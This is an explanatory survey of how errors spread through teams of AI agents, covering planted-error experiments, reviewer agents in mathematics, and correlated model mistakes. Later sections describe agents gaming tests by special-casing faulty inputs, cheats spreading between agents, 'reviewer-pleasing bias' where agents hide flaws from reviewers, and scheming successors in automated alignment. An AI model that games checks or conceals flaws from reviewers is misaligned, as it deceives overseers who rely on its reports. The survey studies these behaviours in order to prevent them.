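A mathematician who doubts one of OpenAI's manuscripts can ask for a Lean proof, but no program can accept or reject the whole of a financial report, a piece of software or a summary of evidence written by agents. To learn how errors spread in such work, researchers usually plant a known error in one agent's work and look for it in what the other agents produce. Most of these experiments use small teams, simple tasks and outdated models, so they are better evidence of how errors spread than of how often current teams make them.

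### What an error amplification of 17.2 measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- Debating agents exchange arguments in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns the parts, checks the results and combines them.
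- In a hybrid team, the workers have a coordinator but can also message each other.

The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the six benchmarks ranged from financial analysis to fixing software bugs. Most of the teams had three or four agents.

According to the paper, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures can't be multiples of the single agent's failure rate, because a single agent failed on about 53% of the tasks, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%.

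The paper uses two measures. The first is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the paper give similar or lower values. Independent teams solved 37.0% of tasks and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio of failures is 63.0/53.4, or 1.18. For centralized teams, which solved 46.3%, the ratio is 1.01. The second measure, which gives the figures of 17.2 and 4.4, is the extra computing work that results from failures of coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens in the agents' logs.

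Even as a measure of wasted work, 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the paper's breakdown of errors lists their coordination failure rate as 0%. Kim and colleagues also attribute the figure to mistakes that cascade to the final output, but one independent agent's mistake cannot spread to another's work. The paper uses one value for each kind of team across all six benchmarks, so the value's effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that differs between the teams. Amplification had no significant effect on success by itself once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

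*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes the two figures alongside a theorem about failure probabilities, which could lead readers to mistake them for ratios of failure probabilities. If three agents each fail independently 10% of the time and one failure spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, which is 2.7 times the rate for one agent. Under the theorem, this ratio can never exceed the number of agents, so a team of four could not reach 17.2.

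### How a false number becomes a conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that wrote reports on companies' finances. A researcher agent took figures from official filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a short report, and a reviewer checked it for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, for example by raising or lowering a dollar amount by 15–40%.

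In one example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher reports $71.2 billion. From this figure, the analyst calculates that costs have risen by 8.3%, and the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, who has no access to the filing, finds the reasoning sound and approves the report. Because the calculation and the explanation both agree with the false number, a consistency check makes it look more reliable.

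Singh and Pawar ran two checks on the text from each agent. They had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims without giving it the correct figures, and they used a simple program to compare the numbers in the text with those figures. All four agents in this experiment ran on GPT-4o mini.

| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
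| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Omission, a simpler cause than concealment, may explain part of the decline, because no check can find a false number that the writer has left out. When Singh and Pawar repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% of the planted numbers were missing from the final reports even without any checks. They count 82 numbers (24%) in the first experiment as surviving undetected, but some of these had probably been left out too.

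The experiment with Gemini also tested gates, which are checks between one agent and the next. Each gate was a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones and told the next agent which to replace. A gate's escape probability is the share of planted numbers that it fails to detect, or 1 minus its detection rate. It was 24.6% after the researcher, 48.3% after the analyst and 89.3% after the writer. Singh and Pawar multiply the three to predict how many numbers survive:

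0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The gates tended to miss the same numbers, whereas the prediction of 10.6% assumes that they miss numbers independently of each other. The gate after the researcher missed 85 numbers, and the other two together caught only five of these. All three gates therefore missed 80 of the 346 numbers, or 23%. Their errors were correlated (Section 1) because they ran the same program against the same reference figures, so a number that got past one gate because of its units or rounding usually got past the others. The share of false numbers in the final reports was 16.2%, between the predicted 10.6% and the 23% that all three gates missed, presumably because some of the missed numbers were left out of the reports anyway.

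The escape probabilities also exaggerate how much harder detection becomes, because each is a share of all 346 planted numbers, including those that earlier gates had removed. Only about a quarter of the planted numbers were still in the writer's text, and the gate there flagged 10.7% of the original total. If it flagged only planted numbers that were still present, it caught about 43% of them. The same calculation gives 74% for the analyst's text and 78% for the researcher's. Detection becomes harder mainly when the writer turns calculations into prose.

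Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a team verifies at all. With gates, 16.2% of the false numbers survived, compared with 58.4% when there was a single check at the end and 60.7% when there was no check. But the check at the end could only flag errors, and no agent corrected the report afterwards. A similar program found two thirds of the planted numbers in the final reports of the first experiment, so sending the reports back for correction would probably have removed many of them. Checking early is still sensible because it leaves less work to redo.

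The gates also had the correct answers, which nobody has for a new research result. Without those answers, the best of five models, Qwen3.5, caught only 87% of the false numbers in the researcher's text. Changed dollar amounts were harder to catch than changed percentages, because a company's costs can be wrong by 13% and still look plausible. For 87 of the 266 false numbers that the gates caught, the next agent left out the number without restoring the correct one.

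### Predicting how far an error will spread

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, try to predict an error's effect on the final answer from tests of the individual agents. They call their model REPA, for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. To fit it, they run a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much the two runs differ at each agent's input and output. Two equations describe each agent:

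change in input = A × changes in the messages it receives

change in output = M × change in input

A is the weight of each message in the agent's input, and M is how much the agent's output changes in response to an error in that input. An agent with M = 0 writes the same thing with or without the error, and one with M = 1 passes the error on in full. The model tracks four kinds of error at once, including factual errors and irrelevant content, so A and M are matrices. With only one kind, they would be ordinary numbers.

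Suppose a researcher reports to an analyst and a writer, and the analyst also reports to the writer. A planted error changes the researcher's input by 0.8.

- The researcher has M = 0.5, so its output changes by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
- The analyst has A = 1 and M = 0.5, so its output changes by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- The writer gives each report a weight of 0.5, so its input changes by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. With M = 0.9, the final answer changes by 0.27.

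Of this 0.27, the direct path from researcher to writer contributes 0.18 and the path through the analyst 0.09. The formula for a whole team adds up the contributions of all such paths:

ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MBz

ŷ is the predicted change in the final answer, and z is the planted change. B adds the planted change to the inputs of the agents that receive it, and M converts these input changes into changes in the agents' outputs. Each factor of W carries the changes one agent further, up to the longest path of L steps, and C selects the final answer. The term I covers the case in which the agent that receives the error also writes the answer. In the example, the W term gives 0.18 and the W² term gives 0.09.

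Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, using six team structures and three Qwen models. REPA was good at ranking the test conditions by how strongly an error affected the answer. Its rank correlation with the measured order was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best model that ignored the steps between the error and the answer. REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the effect. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the simpler model's 0.25 to 0.26. A team's designer could use REPA to choose the less vulnerable of two structures, but should not rely on it to predict how wrong an answer will be.

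The scoring also has two limitations. The scores measure how much a text changed, not how much worse it became. The model that assigned them received a label naming the planted error, with instructions to ignore it, so the scoring was not fully blind.

The accuracy figures from the same experiments do not depend on REPA. When every agent received the planted error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In one team whose agents could all communicate, the shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8%. The largest model was the most accurate without errors but still lost 21 to 33 points when its whole team received one. An early mistake in a shared definition therefore deserves more attention than a mistake in one child agent's part, which is consistent with the arithmetic in Section 1.

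### Finding the agent that caused a failure

After a failure, somebody has to work out from the logs which agent caused it. The agent whose work deteriorated most may not have caused it, because later agents inherit damage from earlier ones. Suppose the quality of the researcher's work falls by 0.6 and that of the analyst's by 0.7. If earlier tests show that the analyst's work usually falls 0.9 times as much as the researcher's, inherited damage explains 0.54 of the analyst's decline and leaves 0.16 unexplained. None of the researcher's decline is explained this way, so the fault probably started with the researcher.

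Yu and colleagues tested this adjustment by disabling the first agent in a team, so that it returned a placeholder instead of an answer. The adjusted method identified the right agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the largest change, and false alarms fell from 23% to 5%. They also disabled agents in various positions and let each method choose one agent to restore to its normal instructions. Restoring REPA's choice raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, compared with 32% for the undamaged team.

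These conditions are favourable because a missing answer is much easier to recognize than a subtly false one. The method also needs a normal run of the same question for comparison, which a team that has spent days on a single attempt at an open problem does not have. Such a team would be better off recording which claims each agent relied on, as the Prove2Me platform did for lemmas.

### Chains that remove errors

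In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found that errors can also shrink as they pass from agent to agent. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including DNA and the Roman Empire. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B wrote the answers, and an automatic system scored the claims from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

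Some of this improvement came from the choice of models. GPT-5.3 evidently always went first in these runs, and LLaMA always last in the chains of three, because their average scores are identical to the averages for all first agents and all third agents, respectively. Another test, which used six different orders, helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first, but 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last. So a little over half of the reduction remains when the same model is compared in both positions.

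The agents removed good material as well as errors. Jamshidi and colleagues traced claims from one agent to the next. The agents corrected 35% of them, weakened a false claim in 19% of cases and left a false claim unchanged in 21%. They made 7% worse, deleted 11% and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4% that had been correct. The share of claims that matched the reference facts fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. An agent can lower its error score by leaving material out, which in a hierarchy would be distillation loss.

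This seems to conflict with the snowball study, but the agents were in very different positions. Those in the cascade study saw the original question and every earlier answer, and they wrote about subjects that models have learned in detail, so any of them could notice a false statement about photosynthesis. In the financial chain, no agent after the researcher could know Boeing's costs without the filing. The findings also overlap, since more than a third of the planted numbers disappeared from the financial reports without any checks. A new research result is more like Boeing's costs, because no agent has learned it in training.

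### An error in the coordinator's instructions

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found hardly any correction. They used six common frameworks for building agent teams and put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice. Some of these teams included agents assigned to review the others' work.

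Their model of the spread is similar to models of an epidemic. If each of k colleagues has adopted the error and passes it on with probability β, the chance that an agent adopts it in the next round is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

For teams in which everyone communicates with everyone, the best fit is β = 0.37, which means that an agent picks up the error with probability 37% from one colleague who has it and 75% from three. Agents dropped the error in at most 2.5% of cases per round. Three colleagues who repeat the same notice add no evidence beyond the notice itself, but an agent that sees only their messages cannot tell that they share a source.

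How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached 100% of the agents. An error that began with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other, because it could spread only through the coordinator.

The test is close to a worst case, since models are trained to follow their instructions and the agents had little reason to doubt the notice. Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, but their evidence is weak because they count the rounds of work an error affects before anyone intervenes, and that number increases almost by definition when the intervention comes later.

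### Facts that never reach the decision

A team can also go wrong even when every statement its agents make is true. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a hidden-profile test, which psychologists developed for human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the worse option, and the facts that would reverse the decision are spread among them.

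In a simple example, four agents choose between candidates A and B. All four know the same two points in favour of A, and each also knows one point in favour of B that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows two points for A and one for B, although the group as a whole knows two for A and four for B. If no agent shares its point for B, the group chooses A unanimously and with confidence.

Anthropic ran 400 such discussions with each of several Claude models. With most models, a majority chose the better option in only 17–36% of cases, which is worse than chance. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the problem was easy once the information was together. Even with the best model, about one group in seven lost information that its members had.

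Some agents may never have mentioned their private facts, and others may have given up once a consensus formed, but the voting figures do not distinguish between these cases. The agents in this discussion were equals, but a lead agent has the same problem when a child's summary omits a fact that seems unimportant on its own. If the lead asks its children only for recommendations, it gets four votes for A, whereas asking for their evidence gives it a chance of choosing B.

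The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) claims that larger models reach near-total agreement and correct almost no errors, whereas smaller ones remain more independent. The improvement with Mythos 5 shows that this pattern is not general, since Anthropic's most capable group was by far the best at overcoming a false consensus. Independence also helps only if the other agents listen when a dissenter has a good reason.

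An agent that believed every colleague would do better in the hidden-profile test but worse in another of Anthropic's tests, where an agent had to choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could detect the lies from contradictions between overlapping reports. Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

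### What each team structure gains and costs

The averages from Kim and colleagues show what the different structures gained from their extra work. Of their measures, context omission is the closest to distillation loss, because it is a failure to use something the agents had already established.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Context omissions | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
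| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 15.8–25.2% | – |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 24.1% | 0% |
| Debating | 47.7% | 26.1 | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | – | 12.4% |

A coordinator cut context omissions by roughly half or more compared with a single agent, depending on which end of the single agent's range is the baseline. But centralized teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and solved no more tasks on average. Hybrid teams took six times as many turns, and their extra lines of communication caused many more misunderstandings.

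The averages combine very different results from different tasks. In financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations separately, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a planning task based on Minecraft, it reduced the rate from 57% to 28%. A single agent built a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent was needed. Teams also gained little on tasks that a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the time. Of the paper's findings, this one held up best in its statistical checks.

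Kim and colleagues infer that in teams of more than three or four agents, each agent has too little capacity to reason. This limit follows from their token budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for the whole team. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 used about 200,000 output tokens per theorem. Coordination takes up a much smaller share of a budget that large, and the November team worked with 1,000 agents.

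Independent agents do better when their work doesn't depend on anyone else's. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and compared them with separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But the separate agents were limited to the core code, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Within the core code, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would have been better than doubling either.

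Building one program together was harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based game in 12 hours. Groups of 80 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, largely because the agents rarely edited each other's files. Only groups running on Sonnet 5 shared work and still completed a high proportion of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and none of the games was good.

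A coordinator therefore helps most when the parts of a task are separable but their results have to be compared. It prevents one worker's error from spreading directly to the others, but its own errors can reach every worker. The plan and shared definitions need checking before the coordinator sends them out, while a correction means changing only one document.

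## Agents as reviewers: what they catch, what they miss and what they copy

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is a team of agents, some of which only review the work of others. In 2026 the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby gave it problem 21.10 of the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory. The team wrote a proof, but one of its reviewers rejected it. Lackenby read the rejected proof, saw how to close a gap in it and completed the proof.

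### A gap the size of one group

A presentation describes a group by a few generating elements and some equations, called relations, that they satisfy. For the eight symmetries of a square (Section 2), let s be a quarter turn, t a reflection and 1 the symmetry that moves nothing. One presentation is

s⁴ = 1, t² = 1, t⁻¹st = s³

If we drop the first relation, the other two describe a group with 16 elements. But s³ is the same symmetry as s⁻¹, so we could also write the last relation as t⁻¹st = s⁻¹. Dropping any one of the three relations then leaves an infinite group. A presentation with this property is called just finite, and problem 21.10 is whether every finite group has one.

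*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that started two lines of work, one to prove a claim and one to disprove it. The agent whose work led to the proof first looked for presentations that are not "just finite" and found a general way to make them. The same group can have both kinds of presentation, so this neither proved nor disproved the claim. The agent submitted a report with a sharper conjecture, and one of the reviewers noticed a method that might prove the original claim. The agent then changed direction and wrote up the proof.

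The proof replaces each relation r = 1 with a new element b and two relations:

r⁻¹br = b² and b⁻¹rb = r²

Together these bring back r = 1. Grouping r⁻¹b⁻¹rb as r⁻¹(b⁻¹rb) gives r⁻¹r² = r, while grouping it as (r⁻¹b⁻¹r)b gives b⁻²b = b⁻¹. So r = b⁻¹, which means r and b commute, and the first relation becomes b = b². Hence b = 1 and r = 1, and the group has not changed.

The remaining step is to show that dropping either new relation leaves an infinite group. In one of the two cases, the proof joins two groups along the powers of r, which works only if both groups contain other elements. Lackenby (2026), in *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation*, identifies a gap in this step, since one of the groups might contain only powers of r. In his published proof, he notes that the original group would then be cyclic, and he treats cyclic groups separately. In fact the original group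 would have only one element, because setting r = 1 makes every power of r equal to 1. That group has a just finite presentation with one generator x and the relation x = 1.

The reviewer was right to reject the proof, because it did not cover the case of a group with one element. The error was local (Section 2), but the agents could not repair it themselves. Lackenby read the objection and thought, "Hang on a second, I know how to fill that gap." Discarding the proof would have lost a sound method because of one missing case. A parent agent that receives only approved lemmas from its children would regularly lose such methods without detecting the loss.

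In later reviews, the agents found two minor problems in Lackenby's revised paper, and the journal's referee noticed that the argument extends to several other classes of groups.

### How the reviews work and how they fail

The user talks mainly to a project coordinator, which assigns goals to other coordinators. These can create agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. An agent that writes code cannot mark it as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer accepts both the code and the tests' expected answers.

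Several reviewers examine each report, with tools for checking citations and running code. The same reviewers return each round, and all of them must approve the report. If the coordinator cannot satisfy them, it tells the project coordinator, and the user sees the report marked as unfinished. The system also keeps its failed attempts, which is how Lackenby was able to read one.

All the proofs are in ordinary prose, so approval means only that the reviewers have run out of objections. Zheng and colleagues describe a "reviewer-pleasing bias," in which an agent that cannot fix a flaw may keep rewriting the argument until the reviewers no longer detect it. They consider this relatively rare but give no figure, and a count would miss the cases that fool both the reviewers and the user. They also report disagreements that never end, in which each revision contains more invented reasoning than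 the last. Users have learned to recognize these and to trust such work less. Reviewer-pleasing bias is more dangerous because the report looks finished.

In repeated review, the author learns from each objection what the reviewer looks for, which is a drawback that a single review does not have. A reviewer who has not seen the earlier rounds would be harder to satisfy by accident, because the author has not been adjusting the text to that reviewer's objections.

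The reviewers do catch real errors. In one combinatorics test problem, they found several logical mistakes, the agents corrected them, and the final answer was right. The best indication of how much such checking misses comes from Aletheia, another DeepMind system, which checks and revises its own solutions before returning them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* reports that Aletheia produced 212 candidate solutions for 700 open problems. People judged 63 of them technically correct, so most of the candidates that passed the system's own checks were wrong. Only 13 of the 63 answered the intended question, and the other 50 had a problem like the mismatches between statements in Section 7. Newer models would presumably return fewer wrong solutions, but a reviewer that checks only the steps of a proof will not detect that the proof answers the wrong question.

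### What a second checker adds

The usual remedy for an unreliable reviewer is a second one. Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share m of errors, and that r is the correlation between their misses (here r is a number, not a relation). The share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the share of errors both checkers would miss if they missed errors independently. The second is the covariance, the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The same formula results if the second checker repeats the first one's verdict on a share r of the errors and decides independently on the rest, because both then miss r·m + (1 − r)·m² of the errors.

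The table applies this to checkers that each miss 10% of errors. It otherwise keeps the assumptions of Section 1, including an error rate of 0.1% per lemma.

| Correlation | Errors both miss | No error left in 1,000 lemmas | No error left in 10,000 lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 95% | 58% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 37% |

With a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing. At 0.5, it still helps, but much less than its overall catch rate of 90% suggests, because it catches only 45% of the errors that the first checker missed.

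Beyond the first few, additional checkers of the same kind catch few additional errors. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors, and all of them give the same verdict on half the errors and decide independently on the rest. Three checkers together then miss 5.05%, and a hundred miss 5%. To get below 5%, the team needs a checker with different weaknesses, such as a proof checker, a program that searches for counterexamples, or a person.

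### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In the first set, which covers 71 models, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, which covers 349 models and mostly has questions with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

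Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often, by about two to seven percentage points, so using models from different companies helps only a little. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this agreement, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same error. Still, the pattern suggests that teams may not be able to solve the problem by waiting for better models.

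The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It can't be used as r in the formula because it leaves out how often both are wrong. The figure matters most when one model grades another by comparing answers. Suppose the grader is wrong on 40% of the questions that the other model got wrong. If they agree on 60% of those, the grader approves 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of the wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

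Their third test measures something closer to r. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers correlated the models' deviations from human ratings. For typical models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This probably overestimates shared error, because any peculiarity in the human rating shifts every model's deviation in the same direction. The test also concerned opinions about job applicants, not gaps in proofs, so the 0.5 in the table is an illustration, not a measured value for mathematical reviewers.

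Copies of the same model are even more alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a game, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

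These agents differed only in their instructions, which were nearly identical. A reviewer with a different task may notice more, as one agent did in the Fermat run (Section 6). It therefore seems better to ask one agent to prove a lemma and another to refute it than to ask both whether the proof looks right. The work on Lackenby's problem began with this division of labour.

### Favouring one's own work and trusting other people's

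A reviewer may also favour a draft because it wrote the draft itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out that many researchers have a separate model do the grading to avoid this. The bias would do most harm where a model's own work is not good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the tasks in an October round of the same evaluation ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. No test can show which version of such work is better.

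Favouring one's own work is a different problem from a shared blind spot. A lead agent with this bias might replace a good section of a report with its own worse version, even if it would have found no error in either. Hiding the author's name would help if the agent favours work labelled as its own, but not if it favours its own writing style. People can check for this bias with little effort by mixing a few pieces of known quality into the work an agent has to rank.

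Too much trust in other sources does similar damage. In Anthropic's test with four scouts, one of which sometimes lied (Section 8), the agent could find the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped. One baseline strategy averaged all the reports, and another dropped a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the best possible result than older ones. If a hierarchy gives no two agents the same ground to cover, its lead agent has nothing to compare. Having two agents derive an important number separately takes more work but creates the overlap. The agents should preferably run on different models, since two copies of one model that make the same mistake will appear to confirm each other.

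### An accepted cheat

Agents learn from approved work as well as from objections. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when the approved work is a reward hack, meaning it got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agent sessions, agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty.

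Suppose a program must add two numbers, and the tests expect 5 for 2 + 3 but 9 for 4 + 4. Correct code fails the second test, but an agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 9 whenever both inputs are 4. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task as specified.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record that showed the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, and honest solutions never passed. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

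The difference between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat. The record in these teams depended on what teammates had actually done, so accepted cheats would have appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy or tempting. In a later experiment Vaid decided how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
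| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large for all three. But the first model, which accounts for about four fifths of the sessions in the study, often cheated without any example. This seems to be because one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't.

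In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, an informal reply to the study, also planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, which agrees with Vaid's result, but none removed it either. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Claude models in general are not immune.

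### Rejecting the cheat

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) cheated anyway. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible.

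Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often gave the acceptance as their reason. The cheat may also simply show them how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. The second explanation accounts better for the copying of rejected cheats, which nobody had permitted. It also suggests an easy improvement, which Vaid has not yet tested. The team could move rejected cheats out of the shared record and keep them elsewhere with the reviewer's reasons. Lackenby needed access to rejected work, which is an argument against deleting it, but the other agents did not need that access.

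Early warnings worked better than rejection. When the work of six teammates included one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent had posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite a warning. A note from an honest agent had almost no effect when it was in the record instead of the chat.

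The habit of cheating carried over to new work mainly when the same agent continued. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. Losing information in a summary (distillation loss) is usually harmful, but here it removed most of a bad influence. Starting a new agent for each task is therefore an easy precaution.

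### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and nothing in the record was labelled accepted. On the first of two problems, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for those with none.

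A single cheat can evidently spread without anyone's approval. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Two problems are too few to show which result is more typical, and the headline figures describe the one where cheating spread. Some agents also cheated before any of their neighbours had, so not every case was copied. Seeing honest teammates fail may have been enough to prompt them. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, while none with an empty record did.

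### Approved examples and honest mistakes

Teams of research agents regularly use accepted work as an example, because it is the easiest way to show a new agent what is wanted. The study suggests that this is risky when acceptance means only that the work passed a visible check. For example, a reviewer might pass a proof that says "the remaining case is similar" when it is not. Later agents could learn that the phrase is acceptable, much as Voevodsky feared that students learn from the papers they read to omit details. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, letting honest agents warn the team before work is accepted, and giving them a way to reverse an acceptance. For proofs, a formal check could replace the hidden tests, if someone has also checked the statement.

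The 94% does not estimate how likely an agent is to copy a teammate's honest mistake. Every agent in the study was told not to use the cheat, which was the only way to pass the test. An agent that assumes a wrong definition breaks no rule, so it cannot take a label as permission to break one, and it usually gains nothing from the mistake. Honest mistakes might spread less for these reasons, or they might spread more because the next agent has no instruction to avoid them. They are certainly harder for a reviewer to see than a line of code that names a test's inputs, so the reviewer's success with 171 of 172 cheats is weak evidence that it would notice a subtle gap in a proof.

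The errors planted in the Section 8 experiments are closer to honest mistakes, but those experiments did not vary whether the wrong statement was labelled as approved. A researcher could adapt Vaid's method to test the effect of the label by putting a plausible false lemma into the shared record, labelling it as accepted for some agents and unchecked for others, and counting how many in each group build on it without testing it first.

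## Handing alignment research to teams of agents: the case against and the replies

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some researchers want to hand much of it to teams of agents, because AI systems may soon improve faster than people can study them. An honest mistake could do more damage in alignment research than in mathematics, since people would use the agents' findings to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to release.

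### The proposal

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on this plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. The plan starts with Agent 0, a system that people have good reason to trust. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to study its successor, Agent 1, and produce an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that Agent 1 is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, people deploy Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each successor is only slightly more capable than the agent before it, so that the earlier agent can do the research needed to assess it.

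These assessments form a chain (Section 1). If the assessment of Agent 1 is wrong, an untrustworthy system helps write all the later assessments.

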